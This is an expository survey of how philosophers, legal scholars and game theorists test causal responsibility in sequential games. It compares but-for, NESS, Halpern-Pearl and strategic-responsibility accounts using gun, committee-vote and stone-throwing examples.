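# Who caused the outcome of a sequential game? Counterfactual and sufficiency-based tests of responsibility

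## Game trees, information sets and two running cases

In a sequential game, several people choose one after another, and their choices together determine the outcome. Theorists of responsibility start from an outcome, usually a harmful one, and ask which players caused it and by which choices. They borrow their tests from law and philosophy. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the event. The two tests agree in many simple cases but can disagree when more people contribute to a harm than were needed to produce it. Sequential play adds a further complication because a player may have to act without knowing what the others have already done.

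Who caused an event, who could have prevented it and who deserves blame for it are separate questions, but in ordinary talk "responsibility" can refer to any of them. A nurse who injects a drug that a stranger has secretly poisoned causes the patient's death, and could have prevented it by withholding the injection, yet hardly anyone would blame her. Someone who watches from the bank while a swimmer drowns could perhaps have prevented the death, but philosophers dispute whether standing still caused it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, ascribe responsibility to a person who can plan and act intentionally, whose actions have a causal link to the outcome and who could have acted otherwise. They avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their analysis leaves out intent, values and norms. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic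 Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, doubt that causation is the only ground for responsibility, and treat raising the probability of a harm as a separate ground.

Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for something that has already happened, and is close to accountability and blame. Forward-looking responsibility is responsibility for avoiding an event while the outcome is still undecided. Heitzig and Hiller (2020) link it to duty in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*.

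### Trees, outcomes and events

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree and call it an extensive-form game, meaning "tree-form" (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). The tree starts from a single point, the root. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, who chooses an action by picking one of the branches leading out of it. A play is a path from the root to an end point, where nobody has any choices left, and the end points are the outcomes. Because branches never rejoin, an outcome fixes the whole course of play that led to it, so two plays that leave the world in the same condition still count as two outcomes.

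Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, models the procedure for executive clemency in Montana as a game tree. A board either denies a prisoner's petition, which ends the matter, or recommends it, in which case the governor grants or refuses clemency. The tree therefore has two decision nodes and three outcomes. An event is a set of outcomes, so "the prisoner stays in prison" consists of two outcomes, denial by the board and recommendation followed by refusal.

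In an ordinary game each outcome also carries a payoff for every player. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, calls a game without the players' preferences a "game-frame". His example is a television show in which two contestants secretly choose to split a prize of $100,000 or to steal it. The rules determine who gets what, but what a rational contestant should do also depends on whether she is greedy or fair-minded. The study of responsibility needs little more than a game-frame, because it does not aim to predict what rational players would do. Heitzig and Hiller mark a subset of the outcomes as ethically undesired, and Baier and colleagues label each end point *E* or not-*E* according to whether the event has occurred.

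Doing nothing counts as an action in these trees, so a person who leaves a gun unloaded has taken a branch, just as a person who loads it has. Whoever draws the tree chooses which branches it has. Heitzig and Hiller warn that the modeller must decide carefully which options and uncertainties to include, and suggest that someone who judges people by their reasonable beliefs should draw only the options that a player reasonably believes she has. Drawing the tree can therefore involve a good deal of moral judgement, before anyone applies a test of responsibility.

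### Chance and ambiguity

Some nodes in a game tree belong to no player. At a chance node, nature moves with known probabilities, as when a dealer draws from a shuffled deck. At an ambiguity node, nature also moves, but the players know only the possible branches, and nobody can justify assigning probabilities to them. Hiller and colleagues include both in a small tree about a self-driving car approaching a deer. Swerving leads to a chance node, where the car avoids the deer with a computed probability *p*. Keeping steady leads to an ambiguity node, because the car crashes unless the deer moves, and nobody can say how likely that is.

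An ambiguity node can also lead to several chance nodes. This combination represents a probability known only to lie within some range, and climate scientists often report their estimates as such ranges.

Heitzig and Hiller take every player to have free will, and hold that one player's guesses about another's conduct should not alter an ideal judge's assessment of responsibility. They therefore do not assign probabilities to the other players' moves, as they would to chance events. To any one player, the others' moves look like ambiguity nodes. The trees in Baier and colleagues have no ambiguity nodes, only players and a nature that moves with given probabilities.

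### What a player knows when she moves

An information set is a group of nodes, all belonging to one player, that she cannot tell apart when it is her turn. In Kuhn poker, the small card game that Farina uses to introduce the idea, nature deals each of two players one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King, so there are six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. If Player 1 holds the Queen, she does not know whether her opponent holds the Jack or the King. The tree has a separate node for each deal, but the two nodes where she opens the betting with a Queen form one information set.

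All nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could work out where she was from her options. Diagrams usually show the grouping with a dashed line. If every information set contains just one node, the game has perfect information, which means that whoever moves knows everything that has happened so far. Shi models Montana's clemency procedure as a game of this kind. In all these models, the players know the tree itself, so they can be uncertain only about where they are in it.

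Strategies and decisions are both defined in terms of information sets. A player's strategy names an action for each of her information sets, including those that play never reaches. If nodes *v* and *w* are in the same set, so that she cannot distinguish them (written *v* ~ *w*), her strategy σ must satisfy σ(*v*) = σ(*w*), because she could not carry out a plan that treated them differently. (Baier and colleagues also let players randomise, in which case the strategy gives a probability for each action.) When Heitzig and Hiller fit the NESS test to game trees, they define a decision as a pair (*y*, *a*), where *a* is the action taken at information set *y*. A player who bets with a Queen against a Jack has made the same decision as one who bets with a Queen against a King, although the two bets are on different branches and may lead to very different outcomes.

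A group of players can also have a strategy, though the models differ slightly on this. For Hiller and colleagues, each member of the group is still limited by her own information sets. Baier and colleagues let a coalition pool what its members have seen and done, so the coalition may be able to distinguish nodes that one member cannot. Heitzig and Hiller count any nonempty set of players as a group, whether or not its members have ever communicated.

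Another standard assumption is perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what she has done or once knew. Formally, the same sequence of a player's own information sets and actions must lead to every node in any one of her information sets. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, construct a single-agent game that lacks perfect recall. At one node the agent knows exactly where she is, but she can choose an action that takes her to a node she cannot distinguish from another. A later move then lets her know her position again. Perfect recall always holds in games where each player moves only once.

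### Simultaneous moves

A tree of the kind described so far has one player at each node, so it cannot directly show two players moving at the same time. The usual remedy is to draw the moves in some order and hide the earlier move from the player who moves later. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and the event considered here is that their choices differ. Player 1 moves at the root, and each of her two branches leads to a node where player 2 moves. A dashed line joins these two nodes to show that they belong to the same information set. Player 2 moves later in the tree, but because she cannot tell the two nodes apart, she has only two strategies, heads and tails, as she would if both players moved at once.

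Heitzig and Hiller also defend the device on physical grounds. Time is continuous, so one of two "simultaneous" acts almost certainly comes first, and what matters is that the later player cannot know about the earlier act. One could equally well draw player 2 at the root and hide her move from player 1. They argue that this arbitrary choice should make no difference to anyone's responsibility, but not every formal measure meets that requirement.

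Other writers allow several people to act at one node. Naumov and Tao do this for a nuclear missile launch in which two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. Drawing the moves in sequence, with the first hidden from the second player, has the advantage of keeping each decision separate, which is necessary for a test that assigns causes to single decisions.

### The gun

In the first running case, the loader either loads a gun or leaves it unloaded. The shooter then either pulls the trigger or does not. The victim dies only if the loader loads the gun and the shooter pulls the trigger.

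The loader moves first, at the root of the tree, and either loads the gun or leaves it unloaded. Each choice leads to a node where the shooter either pulls the trigger or doesn't, so the game has four possible outcomes. The event "the victim dies" contains only the outcome in which the loader loads the gun and the shooter pulls the trigger, which is what happens in the actual play.

The case has two versions, with the same nodes, branches and outcomes.

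- *The informed shooter* knows whether the gun is loaded. Her two nodes form two information sets of one node each, and the game has perfect information. She has four possible decisions, since shooting a loaded gun and shooting an unloaded one are different decisions, and so are the two ways of holding fire. She also has four strategies, one of which is to shoot only if the gun is unloaded.
- *The uninformed shooter* does not know. A dashed line joins her two nodes into one information set, which leaves her two decisions, to shoot or not to shoot, and two strategies.

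Both versions resemble published cases. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a single agent who may shoot a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded, with an ambiguity node in place of the loader used here. In a game from Baier and colleagues, one guard may load the gun, a second may shoot without knowing whether it is loaded, and a third, who has seen everything, may then shoot.

### The committee

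The second running case is a vote. Members 1, 2 and 3 vote in turn on a harmful proposal U. Each must vote for or against, and U passes if at least two vote for it. All three vote even when the first two votes have already settled the result. The tree therefore has one node for member 1, two for member 2 and four for member 3, and ends in eight outcomes.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes for U | Result |
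|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | for | for | 3 | U passes |
| for | for | against | 2 | U passes |
| for | against | for | 2 | U passes |
| for | against | against | 1 | U fails |
| against | for | for | 2 | U passes |
| against | for | against | 1 | U fails |
| against | against | for | 1 | U fails |
| against | against | against | 0 | U fails |

The event "U passes" consists of the four outcomes with two or more votes for U. In the actual play all three members vote for it, so U has one vote more than it needs. The same structure can arise outside committees and without harm. Heitzig and Hiller point out that it also fits an example from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in which three walkers together lift a fallen tree off a jogger although two could have done so. It fits only if none of the walkers can see whether the others are really lifting.

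In the secret ballot, no member knows how another has voted. The tree puts the members in the order 1, 2, 3, but the order is only a drawing convention. Member 2's two nodes form one information set and member 3's four nodes form another, so each member has two possible decisions and two strategies. The decisions in the actual play are "1 votes for U", "2 votes for U" and "3 votes for U".

In the roll-call, the members vote aloud in the order 1, 2, 3, and everyone hears the earlier votes. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study this kind of change in general, where the agents, their options and the rule that fixes the result stay the same, but the agents act in a fixed order and each knows all the earlier actions. Every node in the roll-call is its own information set. Member 1 still has two strategies, but member 2 has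 four and member 3 has sixteen, because member 3 can plan a separate reply to each of the four possible combinations of the first two votes. A description of each decision must now also include the votes the member had heard. Member 1 votes for U, member 2 votes for U after hearing one vote for it, and member 3 votes for U after hearing two, when the proposal already has the votes it needs.

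## The but-for test and the NESS test

A court applies the but-for test by asking whether the injury would still have happened without a particular act, if the other facts had stayed the same. Lawyers also call the test *sine qua non*. The computer scientist Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, and traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748.

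The but-for test works well for the gun example. The victim would have lived if the loader had left the gun unloaded or if the shooter had held fire, so both acts are but-for causes of the death. The test works less well for the committee's secret ballot. If any one of the three votes for U were changed, the proposal would still pass by two votes to one, so no member's vote is a but-for cause.

Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire for which a lightning strike and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so under the but-for test neither caused it. The test can be applied to both events together, since the forest would not have burned if neither had occurred, but that does not settle whether the arsonist caused the fire.

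The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause brings about the event before a second one can. In a story that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's stone hits first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken it, so her throw is not a but-for cause.

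### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the essentials of an alternative to the but-for test in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The American tort scholar Richard Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, named a later test NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* calls the two tests largely identical. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, trace the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill's account of causes as conditions that fall under a general law.

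*The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (Wright, 2011) defines a cause as a condition "necessary for the sufficiency" of a set of earlier conditions that actually occurred and together guaranteed the result. To apply the test, one finds such a set that includes the suspected cause and checks whether the remaining conditions would still guarantee the result. If they would not, the suspected condition is a cause. The votes of members 1 and 2 together guarantee that U passes, whatever member 3 does, but neither vote does so alone, so both are causes. Member 3's vote is also a cause by the same reasoning, paired with either colleague's vote. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning are each sufficient alone, so each is a cause.

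Wright and Puppe describe the difference between the tests as one of strong versus weak necessity. A but-for cause is strongly necessary, because the result would not have happened without it. A NESS cause need only be weakly necessary, meaning necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions, even if another sufficient set was also present.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie published a very similar analysis in 1965. He defined a cause as an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result, or an INUS condition. For example, a short-circuit cannot burn down a house unless something flammable is nearby. The two together are enough, though the house could also have burned in some other way. The NESS test does not require a cause to be insufficient on its own, so a match that suffices for a fire qualifies. It also does not require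 that the result could have come about differently. In the gun case, loading and shooting are the only way the victim can die, so neither act is strictly an INUS condition. Mackie covered such cases by requiring only that a cause be "at least" an INUS condition.

For single events, Mackie also required that every sufficient condition present on the occasion include the candidate cause. The votes of members 2 and 3 are sufficient without member 1's vote, so member 1's vote is not a cause of U's passing on Mackie's account, although it is under the NESS test.

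Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis, as do a growing number of the courts that learn of it. Some practitioners resist it. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects to the related idea of a "causal set" in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that idea, a court could find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. A committee member's vote fits that description. But anyone who rejects the NESS verdict on this ground must explain how a proposal can pass unanimously without any vote being a cause of its passing.

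### The trouble with "sufficient"

Halpern points out that the NESS test does not define sufficiency, and he uses an example from Wright to show why it needs to. Paula poisons a cup of tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison can take effect. The shot killed her, yet "Paula poisoned the tea" and "Victoria drank the tea" together seem to guarantee her death. Drinking the tea alone does not, so the poisoning seems to qualify as a cause.

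Wright answered in 1985 that the poisoned tea would be a cause only if Victoria drank it and was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern agrees that her being alive at that point is crucial but doesn't see how it helps. Suppose Victoria has drunk the tea. Either she is alive when the poison takes effect, and it kills her, or she is already dead. She dies in both cases, so the two original conditions guarantee her death without a third.

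The set may also contain too few facts. Some people might be immune to the poison, and a quick antidote might have saved Victoria, so perhaps the set should include the facts that she was not immune and that nobody gave her the antidote. Halpern asks where such additions would stop.

By 2011 Wright had replied more fully that the test requires causal sufficiency, not just the kind that allows a deduction. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not make the pole tall. A causal law, in Wright's sense, runs in one direction only, from a list of conditions, all of them needed, to a consequence that follows immediately. A set is causally sufficient if it contains every condition on the list. On this view poison kills through a series of steps, each with its own law, and in one of them the poison must act on a living body.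 That step never took place in Victoria's case, so the poisoning did not cause her death, even though one could have predicted her death from it.

The philosopher Richard Fumerton and the lawyer Ken Kress had already argued, in *Causation and the Law* (2001), that this move risks a vicious circle, because an analysis of causation that relies on causal sufficiency assumes what it was meant to explain. Halpern, in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), objects that Wright doesn't define a causal law or say what makes one "relevant" to a case. If a patient dies after taking a new heart drug, the NESS test is of no use until someone knows whether the drug is enough to kill in those circumstances.

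The circularity is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to explain what causation is, but it matters less when we already have a game tree, because the rules of the game determine where each combination of moves leads.

### Structural equations

Halpern's remedy is to write down the causal laws first. A causal model consists of variables and structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the gun, let *L* = 1 if the loader loads it, *S* = 1 if the shooter pulls the trigger and *D* = 1 if the victim dies, and let each be 0 otherwise. The equation is *D* = *L* ∧ *S*, where ∧ means "and". For the fire it is *Fire* = *Match* ∨ *Lightning*, where ∨ means "or". The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left but not vice versa. Facts outside the model, called the context, determine the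 variables at the start of the chain.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates whatever depends on it, to find out what would have happened otherwise. The but-for test consists of changing one variable in this way and checking whether the outcome changes. The philosopher Sander Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that structural equations can also serve as Wright's causal laws, since both have a direction and both describe how nature responds to a combination of conditions. Wright told Beckers that he was sceptical of attempts to base formal accounts of causation on such equations.

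In his 2008 paper, Halpern calls a set of facts sufficient for an event if fixing those facts produces the event in every context. Paula's poisoning would still be a cause under that definition alone, so he strengthens it. A set is *strongly sufficient* if it stays sufficient no matter which other actual facts one adds to it. He counts a fact as a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual facts that would not be strongly sufficient without it.

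In Victoria's case, the model needs a variable for whether she stays alive until the poison takes effect and then dies. This did not happen. If we hold that fact fixed along with the poisoning, her death no longer follows in every context, because in some contexts Sharon never shoots. The shot is therefore strongly sufficient for her death, but the poisoning is not.

The requirement that a set guarantee the outcome in every context is very strict. Halpern gives the example of a vote that bad weather would cancel. The weather is fine, A votes for Mr B, and Mr B wins. But no set of votes guarantees a win in all weather, so by the definition nothing caused his victory. Halpern solves this by considering only a chosen range of contexts.

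Beckers found another fault in Halpern's definition, using a story by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin is supposed to shoot a victim, and his supervisor will do it if he loses his nerve. If he does lose it and she shoots, her shot is a but-for cause of the death, but the definition doesn't count it as a cause. The victim dies in every context, whichever of the two fires, so even the empty set counts as sufficient and her shot is never a necessary addition.

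### Direct causes and chains of causes

Beckers avoids this result by building causation up from single steps. He calls a set of facts directly sufficient for *E* = *e* if *E* has the value *e* however one sets all the other variables in the model. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), he compares this demanding notion with two others. The supervisor's shot passes the test because the empty set is no longer sufficient. If both shots are set to 0, the victim lives.

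He then defines two kinds of cause.

- *C* = *c* *directly NESS-causes* *E* = *e* if both are actual facts and there is a set *W* of actual facts such that *C* = *c* together with *W* is sufficient for *E* = *e*, while *W* alone is not.
- *C* = *c* *NESS-causes* *E* = *e* if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from the one to the other.

Suzy and Billy show why the chain is necessary. Let *ST* and *BT* record whether Suzy and Billy throw, *SH* and *BH* whether their stones hit the intact bottle, and *BS* whether it shatters. With ¬ for "not", the equations are

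- *SH* = *ST*
- *BH* = *BT* ∧ ¬*SH*
- *BS* = *SH* ∨ *BH*

In the actual case every variable is 1 except *BH*, because Billy's stone arrives too late.

Suzy's throw is not a direct cause of the shattering. If *ST* = 1 and both hits are set to 0, the bottle stays whole, so the throw alone is not sufficient. Any sufficient set of actual facts must include *SH* = 1, which is sufficient by itself, so the throw is unnecessary in that set. But the throw is a direct cause of the hit, and the hit is a direct cause of the shattering, so Suzy's throw is a cause by the chained definition. Billy's throw appears only in the equation for *BH*, which is actually 0. His throw can only help make *BH* equal 1, so it directly causes nothing, and no chain starts from it.

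When Suzy does not throw, the chained definition counts this as a cause of the bottle shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable. *ST* = 0 directly causes *SH* = 0. Together with Billy's throw, *SH* = 0 directly causes *BH* = 1, which directly causes the bottle to shatter.

His counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, adds the condition that some other value of the cause would not have NESS-caused the same result along the same path of variables or any part of it. Suzy's failure to throw works through *SH* and *BH*. Had she thrown, she would have caused the same result through *SH* alone, which is part of that path, so her failure to throw is not a CNESS cause. Her actual throw meets the condition because it works through *SH* alone, while not throwing would have needed *BH* as well. The extra condition changes nothing in the committee's secret ballot, because a vote against U could not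 have helped U to pass along any path.

### Mending the but-for test

Another approach keeps counterfactuals at the centre. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which has several versions, as still the most influential account of actual causation, and argues that the NESS idea underlies it. In the original version, a fact is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some suitable change to other variables. For example, the match counts as a cause of the fire because the fire would depend on it if there had been no lightning. Further conditions limit which changes are allowed.

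Halpern's modified version is simpler. One may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, but may change several candidate causes at once. The smallest group of candidates whose change would prevent the outcome is a cause.

In the committee, changing one vote would not prevent the outcome, but changing two would. Each pair of votes is therefore a cause under the modified version, and each single vote is part of a cause, so the modified version identifies the same three votes as the NESS test. *AUDITA* (2026) proves that the two always agree in this way in monotone models, where an additional act can never prevent the event. They agree because one prevents the event by removing at least one member from every sufficient set, and a smallest group that does this contains only NESS causes.

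The agreement can fail when an equation contains a "not". *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) adapts an example in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills a prisoner with his own gun. In the adapted version, C fires only because B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived, but neither change alone would have saved him. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, A's loading is therefore part of a cause of the death, even though B never fired. It is not a NESS or CNESS cause, because without B's shot the loading is not a necessary part of any sufficient set.

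Whether an action counts as a cause can depend as much on the options in the model as on what people did. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one factory owner discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first owner could only have discharged 0 or 15 units, the second owner's discharge is not a cause under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. If the first owner could also have discharged 4 units, the second owner's discharge is a cause, because 4 units would cause the injury with the other 13 but not without them.

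Halpern raises a deeper problem for any definition that uses only the equations. In his example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote is enough for survival, just as either the lightning or the match is enough for the fire. So a test that counts the match as a cause of the fire must also count the antidote as a cause of the survival, which most people would deny. This objection also applies to the NESS test. Halpern responds by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring those less normal than the actual one, such as one in which someone poisons the coffee.

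Scholars still disagree about whether such judgements belong in a definition of causation. In 2025 Holger Andreas and Mario Günther defended the latest of their seven definitions, which includes a condition about which facts are "deviant". They distinguish three kinds of account. In a counterfactual account, we start by supposing that the cause was absent. In a "factual" account, we leave open whether the cause and effect occur, then suppose that the cause does and check whether the effect follows. In a regularity account, such as Wright's or Mackie's, we look for minimal sets of conditions that suffice for the effect under the laws.

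Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that Andreas and Günther's new factual definition is equivalent both to an earlier one that they had called a regularity account and to a version with an explicit counterfactual condition. He places it close to CNESS. He also changes the trainee assassin example so that a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if she does not. Under Andreas and Günther's definition, the supervising assassin's intention to kill is deviant, so the trainee's shot causes the death. The supervising surgeon's intention to operate is proper, so the trainee's operation does not cause the patient's survival. It is hard to see why the supervisor's morals should affect whether the trainee's act is a cause.

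Beckers's equivalence proof covers one family of definitions and does not show that the but-for test is equivalent to the NESS test. The two tests still give different results for every vote in the committee. Beckers has since extended his approach to models that involve chance. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists this 2025 extension, which uses nondeterministic equations.

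### The stone that missed

None of these definitions could single out Suzy without the variables for the two hits. If the model contains only the throws, the equation is *BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT*, the same as for the forest fire, and Suzy and Billy are in the same position. Halpern concludes that to tell the real cause from the preempted one, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome. He compares it to evidence in court that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where one suspect stood. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle and suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle stays whole.

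Baier and colleagues object to that step because nobody decided that Billy's stone would miss, and they want to compare what players chose only with other things the players could have chosen. Their own causal test applies the but-for test to groups. Neither child could have saved the bottle alone, but the two together could have. Because the children's positions are symmetrical, Baier and colleagues hold them equally responsible. To support this, they replace the children with two assassins who shoot at the same moment, neither knowing of the other. They argue that which bullet arrives first may be a matter of physics, but both assassins would be legally and morally responsible.

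Beckers uses a similar pair of assassins and reaches the opposite conclusion. He writes that the slower one obviously did not cause the death and is not responsible for it, although his act is blameworthy. Both sides think the slower assassin is guilty of something, but they disagree about whether he must answer for a death or only for an attempt. Criminal law commonly separates murder from attempted murder, which counts against Baier and colleagues' appeal to legal practice, at least where the two assassins have no common plan.

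Their complaint about missing information is stronger. The equations for Suzy and Billy do not show whether either knew that the other was throwing, or whether Billy would have held back if he had seen Suzy throw first. A game tree can show both. But a tree that contains only the two throws does not represent the stones' flight. A chance node could determine which stone arrives first, but that would be nature's move, not a decision by Suzy or Billy. Braham and van Hees's game-theoretic version of NESS considers only the players' strategies, and a test that similarly considers only their decisions in such a tree must treat the two throwers alike.

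## Responsibility as the power to prevent the outcome

A game tree can also show who had the power to prevent the event. Most researchers who take this approach start from the principle that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated this principle in 1969, although he went on to reject it.

When several people act, "could have done otherwise" is ambiguous. It may mean that a player had a strategy that would have prevented the event whatever the others did, or only that she had one that would have worked given what the others actually did. Jiang and Naumov adopt the stricter meaning and illustrate it with an accident involving Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and a heavy lorry ran into the back of his car. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, whatever the lorry driver did,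 but the lorry driver had no way to guarantee avoiding it. The uncle is therefore counterfactually responsible and the lorry driver is not, even though the uncle was only trying to obey the law, which shows that having the power to prevent a harm is different from being at fault for it.

### What a coalition could have guaranteed

A single player often has too little power to guarantee anything. Baier and colleagues therefore test coalitions, meaning sets of players, and treat each coalition *C* as one player facing everyone else. *C* is *strategically responsible* for an event *E* on a given play if two conditions hold:

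- At some node of the play, *C* had a strategy, consistent with its own moves up to then, that would have prevented *E* from every node in the same information set, whatever the other players did.
- No smaller coalition within *C* had such a strategy at any node of the play.

The strategy must work from every node in the information set, because a player who does not know which node she is at cannot rely on a plan that works at only one of them. This requirement does not change the result in the gun case. The loader could have guaranteed the victim's survival by leaving the gun unloaded, and the shooter could have guaranteed it by holding fire, whether or not she knew the gun was loaded. Each is therefore individually strategically responsible in both versions of the case.

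In the roll-call, where all three members vote for U, no single member is strategically responsible. If member 1 had voted against U, the other two could still have passed it. If member 2 had voted against U, member 3 could still have supplied the second vote it needed. By member 3's turn, U already had two votes. But any two members could have guaranteed U's defeat by voting against it, so each of the three pairs is strategically responsible.

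Baier and colleagues divide a coalition's responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, a formula from economics for dividing up a jointly produced gain. The *n* players join a group one at a time, in each of the *n*! possible orders. In each order, the first player whose arrival completes a responsible coalition gets one point. A player's share is her points divided by *n*!. In the unanimous roll-call, the second member to arrive always completes a pair. Each member arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

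The definition gives these results for the four ways in which U can pass:

| Votes of members 1, 2, 3 | Strategically responsible coalitions | Shares of members 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| for, for, for | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| for, for, against | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| for, against, for | {3}, {1, 2} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| against, for, for | {2}, {3} | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

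Some of these shares go to people who voted against U. When the votes are "for, for, against", member 3 opposes the proposal but still has a third of the responsibility for its passing. An individual who could have guaranteed prevention but did not prevent the event must have made a wrong move. But a coalition can fail because of one member, and the Shapley value still gives the others part of the responsibility.

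Baier and colleagues seem to have overlooked this in one of their examples. Three accident victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Bystanders 1 and 3 help, 2 and 4 do not, and a victim dies. According to the paper, bystander 4 forms the only strategically responsible coalition. But one victim already had help when bystander 2's turn came, so bystanders 2 and 3 together could have guaranteed help for the other two. Neither could have done so alone. By the definition, this pair is therefore strategically responsible too, which gives bystander 4 a share of 2/3 and bystanders 2 and 3 a share of 1/6 each, even though bystander 3 helped.

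### Why a coalition pools its knowledge

A coalition treated as a single player may lack perfect recall. In matching pennies, player 2 does not see player 1's coin, so if the coalition {1, 2} had only player 2's information when she moved, it would not know which coin it had just chosen. Baier and colleagues therefore pool the members' knowledge by splitting the coalition's information sets. Two nodes stay in the same information set only if they shared one in the original game and the coalition's members passed through the same sequence of their own information sets and actions to reach both.

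The pooling of knowledge matters, for example, when player 1 chooses heads or tails, player 2 sees the choice, and player 3 must match it without having seen it. With pooled knowledge, players 2 and 3 can guarantee a match. Without it, they have one plan that works from player 2's node after heads ("player 3 chooses heads") and another that works from player 2's node after tails ("player 3 chooses tails"), but no single plan that player 3 could follow without knowing the choice works in both cases. They would count as strategically responsible on every play that ends in a mismatch, although they could not rule out a mismatch from the start.

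Pooling removes this inconsistency, but it also makes players 2 and 3 responsible for not carrying out a plan that requires player 2 to tell player 3 what she saw, even if she has no way to do so. Under the rule that Hiller and colleagues use, each member of a group can act only on her own information, so the pair would have no such plan.

With pooling, Baier and colleagues can connect responsibility on one play with responsibility for the game as a whole. A coalition is *forward responsible* for avoiding *E* if it has a strategy at the start that prevents *E* on every play, and no smaller coalition within it does. They prove that in games with perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible coalition for every play on which *E* occurs, and no smaller coalition within it meets that condition.

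A strategy that works from the start of the game also works from the first node of every play, which proves one direction. For the other direction, consider each play that ends in *E* and find the first information set on it from which the coalition could have prevented *E*. No play can pass through two of these sets. If a play passed through one and then another, perfect recall would mean that every play reaching the later set had already passed through the earlier one, so the later set would not have come first on any play. The coalition's plans at these sets therefore never conflict, and together they form one strategy for the whole game. Since every play that would end in *E* passes through one of the sets, this strategy always prevents *E*.

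Member 3 of the committee is strategically responsible alone when exactly one of the first two members votes for U, but not when both do. Because the condition for forward responsibility must hold on every play, she is not forward responsible alone. Every forward responsible coalition in the roll-call is a pair.

### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 chooses heads and player 2 chooses tails. Either could have produced a match by choosing the other side, but neither could have known that. Neither is strategically responsible alone, yet each made a difference in the ordinary sense. Baier and colleagues capture this with *causal responsibility*. Given a strategy for every player, a coalition is causally responsible for *E* if it could have prevented *E* by changing only its own strategy, with the other players' strategies and nature's actual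 moves held fixed, and no smaller coalition within it could have done the same.

In effect, the coalition guesses the others' strategies correctly. Each player in matching pennies is causally responsible for the mismatch. A strategy that works whatever the others do also works against what they actually do, so every strategically responsible coalition contains a causally responsible one. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, explain the difference in terms of awareness. A strategically responsible coalition could have avoided the event and was in a position to know it, while a causally responsible one may have caused the event inadvertently.

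Causal responsibility is the but-for test in a new form. To prove this, Baier and colleagues turn a causal model into a game. Each variable that has an equation becomes a player, who moves after the variables her equation depends on and sees everything that has happened so far. Her possible actions are the variable's possible values, and her strategy is its equation. A set of these players is causally responsible for an event exactly when the corresponding set of facts is a but-for cause of it. The proof treats variables such as "Billy's stone hits the bottle" as players, although Baier and colleagues refuse to hold variables of this kind responsible. It should therefore be taken to show only that the two formal tests match.

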